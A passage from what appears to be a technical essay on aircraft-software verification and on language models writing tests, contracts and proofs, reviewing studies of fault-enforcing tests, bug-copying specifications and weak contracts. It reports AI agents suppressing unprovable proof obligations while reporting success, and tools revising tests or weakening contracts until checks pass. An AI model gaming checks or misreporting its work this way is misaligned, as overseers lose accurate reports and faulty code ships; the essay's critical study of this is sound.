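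In practice, teams combine tools with review. At Airbus, the prover checks that each contract specifies some behaviour for all possible inputs, and an engineer then checks by hand that the contract gives the value of each output in each situation. At Dassault, colleagues review one another's assertions, which is manageable because 90 percent of them are simple ranges. Under the 2010 draft of DO-333, a team that could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis, and so to running tests.

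### A proof against a copied clause

The faulty gear warning from earlier computes L and (S or U), although the requirement is L and S and U. Suppose an engineer writes the function's contract by reading the finished code, so that the postcondition contains the same "or". The prover checks the function against this postcondition and the proof succeeds for every input, but the warning will still sound on every normal landing.

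The four substitute checks don't help.

| Check | What the team finds in the faulty function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | The proof holds for every height, speed and gear position | Pass |
| Complete, as far as tools can check | The clause gives an output for every combination of inputs | Pass |
| Dataflow | The warning depends on height, speed and *all_locked*, as the design allows | Pass |
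| Extraneous | Every part of the expression can run and traces to the clause | Pass |

The same thing happened with the four tests whose expected results came from the code. They all passed and gave full MC/DC. A proof makes the mistake more convincing because it covers millions of inputs instead of four. But by the earlier probability argument, a successful proof adds no evidence that the warning is right. At most, the proof would reveal a copying error.

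Two parts of DO-333 could still catch the fault. A reviewer has to compare the contract with the requirement above it and might notice the "or". The remaining tests on the target computer could also catch it if their expected results come from the high-level requirement. For example, the earlier test at 500 feet and 200 knots with a leg unlocked would fail. But a team that ran this test only to look for failed contract checks would miss the fault, because the program does exactly what the copied contract requires.

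When a proof replaces the tests, the rule against deriving tests from code therefore has to apply to the specification. The contract clauses express the requirement in a proof, as the expected result does in a test, so they have to come from the requirement, whether an engineer, a tool or a language model writes them. Romanski and colleagues require anyone who writes requirements from existing code to show some understanding of what the code is for, and that condition seems right for contract clauses as well.

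Proof annotations such as loop invariants can be derived from the code. An invariant for the loop over the three gear legs has to describe how that particular loop works, so the natural way to write it is to read the loop. This is safe because the prover checks the invariant, and the invariant doesn't change what the postcondition requires.

A precondition can hide an error in the code by excluding the inputs that expose it. When the proof of the gear warning fails for negative heights, adding the precondition "*height* is not negative" makes the failure disappear. An invariant might do the same, which makes it easy to mistake a precondition for a similarly harmless aid. With an invariant, however, the prover must still cover all the original inputs. Unless the engineer can point to something outside the function that prevents negative heights, the precondition has come from the code.

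## What happens when a language model writes tests after seeing the code?

According to FAQ 44, testers who read the code tend to take their expected results from it. This claim is hard to test on people, because an engineer who has read a program can't forget it on request. It is easier to test on a language model, which starts each session with only its training and its prompt, the text it is given. Researchers can show the model the code in one session, withhold the code in another, and compare the tests it writes.

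A developer can ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for the tests. If the faulty gear warning were written this way, the model would have the expression L and (S or U) in its context when it wrote the tests.

### Early experiments

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked four models to judge whether an assertion was right for some Java code. An assertion is the line of a test that compares the program's output with the expected result. GPT-4o-mini accepted correct assertions 60 percent of the time when the code was correct, but only 47 percent of the time when the code contained a mutation. In a later revision of the paper, the researchers repeated this with GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, and acceptance fell from 92 percent with correct code to 65 percent with mutated code. Warning GPT-4o-mini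 that the code might be buggy didn't change the pattern.

The paper concludes that models mostly follow what a program does rather than what it should do. However, the evidence came from models judging assertions. When they wrote their own, the code was always correct, so what it did and what it should do were the same. The paper also found that models judged less accurately when tests and variables had meaningless names, such as *test0*. A descriptive name like *shouldThrowForExistingPath* contains a small piece of the requirement.

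Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven models write whole tests. For each task, the prompt combined a description with either a correct or an incorrect program. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80.4 percent of the tests had the right expected result when the prompt contained correct code, compared with 57.1 percent when it contained incorrect code. The share of bugs detected fell from 87.4 to 75.0 percent. On 41 bugs from real projects, where the prompts contained only code, the share detected fell from 13.5 to 7.1 percent.

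### Tests written with and without the faulty program

The more useful comparison for a developer who has just received a program of unknown quality is between showing the model that program and showing it no program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) made this comparison in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using faults that models had produced.

Five models each wrote ten programs for every task in three public collections of Python problems: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers ran the programs against each collection's own tests and kept those that gave wrong answers without crashing and failed no more than half of the tests. If several programs remained for a task, they kept only the one that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find.

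The models then wrote tests from the task description, from the faulty program, or from both. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the collection's correct program. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, and tests written after seeing the faulty code detected about 14 percent.

Once the models had the code, they made little use of the description. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. A team therefore can't assume that a model will work from the requirement just because it is in the prompt.

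The researchers also tried several methods that might have reduced the harm. In one, the model summarised the code before testing it. In chain-of-thought, it reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour. In chain-of-verification, it wrote the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. The last method imitated an ordinary coding session, in which the conversation already contained the request for the program and the faulty program as the model's reply. The table shows how many percentage points lower detection was than with tests written from the description alone.

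| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

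All these losses were statistically significant. The paper's stated averages for chain-of-thought (13.4) and for the shared conversation (11.7) are each about a point below the averages calculated from these figures, so the table may contain one or two misprints, most likely the 25.8. Such errors wouldn't change the conclusion that asking the model to reason harder did not make up for having shown it the code.

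The evidence suggests that the code misled the models about what the program should return, rather than about which inputs to try. Tests written from the description were not more numerous, and they didn't consistently run more of the code. Often, fewer of them used an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ. Yet they detected more faults, presumably because they more often had the right answer for the inputs they did try. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure the correctness of the expected results directly. It fits the earlier argument that code can be a useful source of inputs but not of expected results.

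On MBPP, the researchers replaced the task descriptions with three deliberately weakened versions. Tests written from these alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full descriptions and the code.

Even the better method missed about three-quarters of the faults, partly because the faults were selected to be hard. Another likely reason is that a model that misreads a task while writing the program may misread it again while writing the tests, even in a new session. The tasks were also short exercises, and the description of a large system might leave out much more of what a tester needs.

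### How "keep the tests that pass" builds the fault in

Many tools that generate tests with a language model run each new test on the current code. If the test fails, the tool either has the model revise it or discards it. This makes sense when the code is known to be correct and the team only wants to detect later changes. When the code is faulty, the same filter removes the tests that found the fault.

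Suppose such a tool is testing the faulty gear warning at 500 feet and 200 knots with one leg unlocked. The model first writes a test with the expected result "off", as the requirement specifies. The program turns the warning on, so the test fails, and the tool sends the failure back to the model. The model changes the expected result to "on", the test passes, and the tool keeps the test. The project now has a fault-enforcing test, which will fail as soon as somebody corrects the "or".

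Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from three open-source Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They made 60,780 mutants of the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. Each represented a faulty change that the project would have accepted.

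Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty change. It saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, but not the correct version or a separate requirement. It had up to six attempts to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines. The researchers ran the final test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
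|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

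The table also shows why a better model can't fix the usual filter. A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty code by definition, so a tool that keeps only passing tests discards them all. Charoosaei and colleagues could count some of these tests only because they kept tests that were still failing after the last attempt. Applying the filter strictly to their figures leaves only the fault-enforcing and weak tests, and raises the fault-enforcing share to about 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas.

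These rates apply to tests written for code that contains a fault. They don't mean that a fifth of all generated tests in a healthy project are wrong, because most changes there presumably don't contain a fault.

In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverts a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raises an error, and the generated test passes only if it does. Between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests checked for an error of some kind. A reviewer could look for these first, since anyone who knows what the function is for should find it odd that a default call must fail for the test to pass.

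The experiment is limited because its faults were mutants, some of them unrealistic, and the researchers used only one fairly small model. They also can't separate the model's own tendency to copy from the effect of the filter and the repeated revisions. They recommend methods of testing that don't require a test to pass, and suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code.

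### How long the wrong tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests and their faults through as many as 49 later pull requests. Between 83 and 91 percent of the tests still required the faulty behaviour at the end. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code for some other reason. Only seven tests, all in pandas, came to detect their faults.

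The developers' own later tests exposed 36 percent of the faults in SciPy, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas. Even when one of these tests exposed a fault, the generated test still passed only if the fault was present, so a maintainer would have found that the two tests contradicted each other.

Some of this persistence follows from the simulation's design, because nobody reviewed or corrected the generated tests. The simulation does show that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident, but it can't show how quickly a developer who noticed the fault would recognise the test as wrong.

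To see whether the faults would accumulate, the researchers added them one after another to the same codebase, each with its fault-enforcing test. Some of these simulated histories reached more than 20 simultaneous faults. The faults interfered with one another and made the tests fail in at most 0.37 percent of runs. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83 to 92 percent of the faults. The projects' own tests individually caught 14 to 30 percent, although the figure could be as high as 57 percent in SciPy because some failures could not be traced to a particular fault. The researchers call this a deliberately adverse stress test, so it isn't an estimate of what a real project would accumulate.

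### When the model expects a different program

The tests a model writes don't always follow the code it sees. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) took programs from a large public collection and changed one line in each so that it behaved differently. They asked eight models to write tests for the changed programs, without describing what the programs should do.

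The models wrote 119,163 tests, and 23,977 of them (about a fifth) failed on the program in the prompt. More than 99 percent of the failing tests passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. In one case, the original program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the changed version skipped the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, although the code in the prompt would return 9.

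Haroon and colleagues treat the changed program as the new requirement and count these tests as errors. They believe the models remembered the original program from their training data. A model could also have worked out the program's usual purpose from the unchanged lines. Either way, if the change had been an accidental bug, the same test would have exposed it.

Charoosaei and colleagues found fault-revealing tests in less than 5 percent of cases. The contrast with Haroon and colleagues, who let the models repair tests that didn't compile but not tests that compiled and then failed, suggests that the filter matters a great deal. But the programs also differed, and the usual behaviour of a small public exercise is easier to recall or guess than that of a new line in a scientific library.

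Recall is also a poor substitute for a requirement. A model trained on another aircraft's gear warning might generate tests for a limit of 500 feet instead of 800. Its test at 600 feet would then fail on a correct program, and the model could not determine which limit this aircraft needs.

### A fresh session and a different model

If reading the code can bias a tester, a team could give the specification to a new session that hasn't seen the program. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested this on three small Python services that store data between requests. One handled documents and payments, another room bookings, and the third equipment loans. Each had a specification with ten requirements. The researchers wrote the first service themselves, and two outside models wrote the others.

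In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the builder. It read the specification and a few example tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and corrected both for up to five rounds. A verifier in a new session then wrote more tests. The researchers measured all the tests against 46 seeded faults, each a small edit to a correct reference program. They repeated the process five times for each service. The table gives the average percentage of faults detected.

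| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All 46 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| New session, specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| New session, specification and program | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| New session, first without the program and then with it | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| The same sequence with GPT-5.5 | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

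Sion and April registered the comparison between the builder and the two-step verifier before running the study. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference came entirely from two services. On the equipment loans service, both found the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

Most of the interactions that the builder's tests missed were ones it had programmed correctly. For example, a payment request can carry a key that stops a retry from charging the customer twice. The specification attached this key to the user, so it should still work after the user logs in again. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested a second login, so all its tests still passed when a seeded fault attached the key to the login session instead.

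Some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than from the new session. The verifier used between 67,000 and 126,000 additional tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each run of a service. When it could see the program, it also received examples of mutants that its tests had missed. The builder had no comparable extra stage to write more tests.

The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents specification, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. Claude raised some of these when it worked without the program, which was another advantage of starting with the specification. The builder and the verifier that had the program from the start raised none.

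Using another provider's model did not improve fault detection. GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than the new Claude session and about as many as the builder. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens, about 70,000 against 126,000.

The study was a poor test of the main possible benefit of a second model. A different model should help most when the builder's model tends to misread a requirement in a particular way and would repeat the mistake in a new session. The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading for the other model to catch. The result is some evidence for starting a fresh session before paying for another provider, but very weak evidence that using different models doesn't help.

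### Wrong tests from an independent verifier

A tester who works only from the specification can still get an expected result wrong. The test then fails on a correct program, and somebody has to find out why. Sion and April call these false oracles. They appeared to be common at first, because between 7.0 and 11.4 percent of the verifiers' tests failed on the reference program.

Most of these failures came from the researchers' harness, the program that ran the tests. Some tests were written as one function to be run with several sets of inputs, but the harness called every function with no inputs. Those tests crashed on every program, whether or not it was correct. They made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. When one builder was sent these failures as faults in its program, it identified the problem and correctly left its code alone.

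After the researchers separated out this defect, genuine false oracles made up 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests, compared with 0.6 percent of the builder's. Many of them required behaviour that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode. The researchers also ran the affected tests properly and rescored the detection results. The two-step verifier then found 221 of 230 faults (46 faults in each of five runs) and the builder found 196, so the main conclusion still held.

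If a single failure blocks a release, even a few wrong expected results in the tests can hold up correct programs. After the harness was fixed, the two-step verifier's tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, and the tests written from the specification alone would have blocked 6. A team that adopts independent tests therefore needs someone to judge disputed failures, or developers may learn to ignore them.

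*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026), a small pilot, shows that the error rate depends heavily on the task and the model. The researchers took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each, based on the developers' fix. Five models then wrote code to produce the expected results from each requirement, without seeing the library's code. The best model's results matched the researchers' reading of the requirement in 89 percent of cases, and the weakest model's in 66 percent.

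All five models except Gemma-3n agreed more closely with the requirement than with the library's actual behaviour, though only by about two to three percentage points. The direction is unsurprising, since the models had only the requirement to work from. But the pilot's errors show that withholding the code doesn't make a model good at following a requirement. Every model struggled with a rule about choosing a number type by counting digits, and several did poorly on a whitespace rule that another model had rated as the clearest of the ten requirements.

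### Why the code hurt in one study and helped in another

Konstantinou and colleagues found that adding the program to the description lowered detection by about 13 percentage points. In Sion and April's study, the verifier did three points better with the program than without it. The simplest explanation is that the programs in the first study were faulty, while the builder's programs in the second were correct.

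If the verifier had copied an expected result from the builder's program, that result would have been correct. The seeded faults were in separate copies of the reference program, and the verifier never read those copies. Its tests were therefore similar to the earlier example of recording version 1's outputs to check version 2, where the tests are useful if version 1 is correct. The 2024 results from Huang and colleagues support this explanation, because the tests got worse when incorrect code replaced correct code for the same tasks.

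But the two 2026 studies differ in other ways. Sion and April used a newer and probably stronger model, and they gave it detailed specifications instead of short task descriptions. Such a model might notice that faulty code contradicts the specification and follow the specification. The verifier's three-point gain might also be due to the mutants it received along with the program, so reading the code may have contributed nothing.

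Charoosaei and colleagues don't settle this either. Their model had no separate requirement to follow, and it had to revise its tests until they agreed with the code. Their results show the risk of that process more than they show how well a model with a good specification avoids being misled by faulty code.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same specification and the same number of attempts to three groups of new sessions. The first group would get no program, the second a correct program, and the third a faulty one. The researchers would then run every test on that faulty program and on a correct one, and count the faults detected and the false oracles. They would repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger model.

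For the gear warning, all three groups would receive the requirement that the warning sound when the aircraft is low, slow and gear-up, and the third would also see the program's condition, L and (S or U). If copying is the main problem, the third group should detect fewer faults than the group that saw no program, even with the stronger model. If the problem was that earlier models were too weak, the difference should shrink or disappear as the model improves.

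The faults should include real misreadings of the specification as well as mutants, because a new session of the same model might repeat a misreading. Running the experiment with and without the pass-only filter would show how much of the harm the filter causes. Two more groups would help explain the results on independence. In one, the original builder would get the same extra budget as a new session, to separate the effect of a fresh start from that of extra effort. In the other, a different provider's model of similar measured ability would test the programs that the builder got wrong.

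## What goes wrong when one AI writes the specification, the code and the proof?

A developer can ask a language model for a proof instead of tests. The model writes a formal specification, a program and any annotations the prover needs, then revises them until the proof succeeds. The prover's result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so this looks safer than letting a model test its own code, but the same model wrote both the program and the specification that the prover checks it against.

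A valid proof can then accompany a wrong program in at least five ways. The table shows how each could happen in the gear warning.

| Failure | In the gear warning | What the proof guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification repeats the code | The postcondition, written from the faulty function, is L and (S or U) | The function computes L and (S or U) for every input | That the crew needs a warning in those cases |
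| The specification and the code share a misreading | "At least one leg is not locked down" becomes "no leg is locked down" in both | The warning follows that reading for every input | That the warning sounds when one leg jams |
| The specification omits a property | No clause mentions a go-around | Every clause that exists holds | That the warning stays off during a go-around |
| The specification is too weak | The only clause requires the warning to be off at 800 feet or higher | No warning sounds at 800 feet or higher | That a warning ever sounds |
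| The proof rests on an unproved assumption | A precondition excludes negative heights, but the altimeter sends −2 feet just above the runway | The warning is right for every height from zero upwards | What happens at −2 feet |

Omission and weakness overlap. In this section, a specification omits a property if no clause addresses it, and is too weak if a clause addresses the right behaviour but still allows wrong results.

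### A fault that enters from the code

In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) planted a small bug in each of 50 C programs. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, to specify each program with a contract, three times per program and without a requirement to work from. When the functions had meaningful names, the model noticed the bug in 110 of 150 attempts.

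One program was supposed to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but it started its comparison one position past the last letter. The model noticed the bug but still put it in the contract, writing, "we have to add annotations based on the code as given." The researchers found a similar decision in every reasoning trace that they examined. According to the paper's introduction, models almost always specified the intended behaviour, but these traces show the opposite under the original prompt.

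The researchers had asked the model to describe the program's behaviour, so its response was reasonable. When they changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the contracts came closer to what the programs were meant to do, though the researchers did not count how often.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement as well as code. The code was 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, and the requirement was the contest's description. The models were not told that the programs were faulty. For each program, each model wrote a contract with its proof annotations, and the prover Frama-C then tried to verify the program. Because every program was wrong, a faithful contract should have made the proof fail.

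| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful contract, proof fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Contract follows the bug, proof succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Contract too weak, proof succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Wrong contract, proof fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Researchers' method could not classify it | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Contract had invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

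About a quarter of the contracts were faithful. In 111 of the 2,709 attempts (4.1 percent), the contract matched the bug and the prover accepted the program. In another 74, the prover accepted a wrong program because the contract was too weak to expose the bug. The researchers separated these two groups by running the contracts as checks on test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. The total of 185 is more reliable because it only counts the wrong programs that the prover accepted.

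The 4.1 percent figure probably understates how often the specification copied the bug. A proof can fail because a loop invariant is missing, even when the contract matches the buggy code. The 368 wrong contracts whose proofs failed accepted at least 60 percent of the incorrect outputs in the tests, and some may also have copied the bug.

The same study also has figures for correct programs, so we can estimate how much a successful proof should change our confidence that a program is correct. By the probability rule used earlier for tests, a successful proof multiplies the odds that the program is correct by the success rate for correct programs divided by the success rate for faulty ones. The table shows this factor, calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts, for contracts that the models wrote from both the requirement and the code.

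| Kind of program | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs proved | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 87 of 144 (60%) | 60 of 216 (28%) | 2.2 |
| Branches but no loops | 96 of 177 (54%) | 67 of 363 (18%) | 2.9 |
| Single-level loops | 88 of 663 (13%) | 53 of 1,209 (4%) | 3.0 |
| Nested loops | 6 of 516 (1%) | 5 of 921 (1%) | 2.1 |
| All | 277 of 1,500 (18%) | 185 of 2,709 (7%) | 2.7 |

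If a program is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises the probability that it is right to only 73 percent. A proof against a correct, complete specification would establish that the program is right. The low overall rate of false acceptance is also misleading, because it is low largely due to proofs failing on loops. The prover accepted more than a quarter of the faulty programs that were as simple as the gear-warning function.

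The factor varied widely between models, from 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.0 for DeepSeek-v4-pro to 6.9 for GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a model that reasons first might do better.

Another of their results shows why a search for successful proofs can favour contracts that copy the code. When the code was correct, the models' contracts led to a proof 22.7 percent of the time if the models saw only the code, but 18.5 percent if they also saw the requirement. One requirement defined a diamond of cells by building each size from the one before. GPT-5.5 wrote a contract in the same form, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula in the program satisfied it. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the contract, and the proof succeeded at once.

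A model that revises its specification until the prover accepts it might therefore bring the specification closer to what the code actually does. Wang and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. On the faulty programs, several rounds of revision raised the total number of faithful contracts across the three models from 680 to 799, but GPT-5.5's number fell from 256 to 251. Their procedure could also stop after a failed proof if a model judged the contract faithful, a protection missing from any procedure that stops only when the proof succeeds.

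### A misreading that the code and the specification share

As with tests, keeping the code from a model doesn't stop it from misreading the requirement the same way twice.

*AuXSpec* (2026) counts errors shared by two formal versions of the same specification. Each problem in its collection has a postcondition stated in logic and a second version that a computer can run, with a Lean proof that the two are equivalent. One researcher compared all 300 test problems with their descriptions by hand. Only this review caught 9 of the 14 wrong specifications, and all 9 already had a completed equivalence proof. The proofs were valid because the two versions accepted exactly the same outputs, but those were not the outputs the description asked for.

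A mistake that appears only in the specification is easier to notice. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a model that had to specify a function returning the first longest string in a list. Its specification required every position of the chosen string to come no later than any position of a longest string. If the longest string appears twice, its second position would have to come no later than its first, which is impossible. A correct program therefore can't be proved to meet the specification, and the failed proof gives someone a reason to look for the mistake.

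*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger project at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote security software in Ada and SPARK, using first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the specifications but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, the individual facts it has to establish, such as that an array index stays within range. Of these, 44,241 concern the agents' work and 5,039 belong to a component that a human wrote.

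The total is a poor measure of how much behaviour the project proved. For many modules, the proofs covered only run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow, access outside an array, and reading a variable before it has a value. A function that always returned zero could pass those checks. A proof of functional correctness is stronger because it shows that the code computes what a formal model specifies.

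| Module | What the prover established |
|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the layers that parse certificates and web messages; no run-time errors in the parts that handle signatures |
| Hash map, written by a human with contracts supplied | Functional correctness |
| LMS/HSS signatures | No run-time errors; a signature made with a newly generated key passes verification |
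| Ed25519 signatures; the ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and XMSS schemes | No run-time errors |
| SSH, IKEv2, and the TLS 1.3 and Matrix client | No run-time errors |

FrodoKEM, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, comes in several parameter sizes. Its encoder packs a message into a list of numbers, and the number of message bits in each entry depends on the parameter size. The AI agent's encoder always used two bits, which is correct only for the smallest size. The prover verified every proof obligation, and the smallest size also passed the official tests, which pair inputs with published outputs. Only the official tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

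Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Strictly, FrodoKEM was proved only to be free of run-time errors, so no contract clause specified the number of bits. Even a functional proof might not have caught the error. If the agent had written the missing clause from the same reading of the standard, the clause would also have required two bits, and the prover would have accepted the encoder.

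### A property that nobody specified

The agents also wrote a prototype of SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote logins. When two computers connect, they agree on a secret K and compute a hash H of their exchange. Each then derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order: K, H, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent's program put X before H.

The prover discharged every obligation for this module, but none of them concerned the order of the fields. The opening exchange also appeared to work, because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The error showed up when the program tried to exchange its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a separately written implementation. Testing the program against itself would have missed the fault, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated normally.

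The proof that the code had no run-time errors still held. It ruled out, for example, an array overflow in the key derivation, a kind of error that has caused serious security holes in other software. But the program couldn't complete a login, so reporting only "every obligation proved" would have given a false impression of it.

Some omitted properties can't be expressed in a functional contract. An encryption routine can return the right result for every input and still reveal its key through small differences in how long it takes. Philipp checked several modules for this with timing tools, which can find a leak but can't prove there is none.

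### Clauses that a wrong program satisfies

A specification in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the original list and occurs once in the result. The prover accepted a model's code that returned the empty list, which meets both conditions.

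The number 5, for example, is in the original list but not in the empty result, where it occurs zero times rather than once. Both sides of "exactly when" are false, so the condition holds, and the same is true of every other number. The empty list is also in order. The author probably meant that every number in the original list must appear in the result and that none may appear twice.

That specification came from an existing benchmark, but a model that writes its own can leave the same kind of loophole by accident. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. For a lowercase letter, the model's contract requires only that the result lie between A and Z, so a function that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. For any other character, the contract allows any result. The prover accepts the real function against this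 contract, but it also accepts the function against a contract whose only postcondition is "true".

A tool that repairs code and contracts after a failed proof can weaken the contract, because deleting a clause that is too hard to prove makes the failure disappear. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes such a tool and reports that repair improved the results only when the tool could not delete the parts of the contract that describe what the program should do.

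### Facts that the proof assumes

In one recent case, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. It proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data below a size limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing the result, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, revealed a buffer overflow. The bug was in the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs rely on and which the proof had assumed was correct.

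The post quoted on jmason.ie (2026) also contains evidence for proof. In 105 million executions, the tests found no memory faults in the translated library itself. They found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and the blogger attributes it to a missing specification. The theorem about compressing and decompressing applies only to data produced by the library's own compressor, but an attacker can send any file.

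Philipp lists similar assumptions. The code that obtains random numbers and the code that handles network connections lie outside SPARK, so their contracts are unproved. If the random numbers were predictable, every proof would still be valid, but an attacker could work out the keys. The agents also suppressed some obligations they could not prove and reported success. Human reviewers caught this.

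A machine-checked proof also depends on the prover being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a bug in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 made a bogus proof appear to have been checked.

Formal verification suffered from unproved assumptions and missing properties before AI began writing proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines false assurance in formally verified cryptographic libraries. When one AI writes the specification, the code and the proof, no second author is likely to ask about these gaps.

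### Specifications written before the code

If a model writes the specification before any program exists, it has no code to copy. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, using 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model received a requirement and a function signature, which gives the function's name and the types of its inputs and output. It wrote a specification and then a program to satisfy it. The researchers hid a reference program and a hand-written list of obligations from the models. The obligations included what the function must return and which data it may change. An automatic check then determined whether the model's specification implied every obligation on the list.

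Averaged over four models, the provers accepted 71.0 percent of the programs, but only 44.1 percent both passed and had a specification that covered every obligation. So in nearly two of every five successful proofs, the specification left out or weakened at least one obligation, even though the model had no program to copy from.

The gap was much larger in C than in Python. With Claude Sonnet 5, the prover accepted 73 of the 100 C programs, but only 30 also had full coverage. In Python, the figures were 79 and 76. C contracts have to cover things like which memory a function may use and change, so there is more to forget. Full coverage is a strict standard, and some of the missing obligations may have been minor.

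Passing more proofs did not necessarily mean proving more of the requirement. When DeepSeek V3.2 could repair its C programs after a failed proof, the number that the prover accepted rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also had full coverage rose only from 8 to 11. The repairs could change the code and the proof annotations but not the specification, so they could not add an obligation that the specification lacked.

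More complete specifications were sometimes harder to satisfy. When the researchers had the models list the requirement's individual constraints before formalising them, average coverage rose from 72 to 78 percent, but the number of accepted programs for Kimi-K2.7-Code in Rust fell from 91 to 60. A company that rewarded its agents for completed proofs would be rewarding them for weaker specifications.

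Still, specifications written without the code can catch real faults. *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models wrote postconditions from natural-language descriptions. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

A middle course is to let the specification writer see what a program returns but not how it works. The method in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) runs a reference program to label test outputs, then checks the specification against those tests without using the program's code. This prevents a model from copying the code's expressions. But if the reference program returns a wrong output for a tested input, the specification can still inherit the error.

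### What a correct specification is worth

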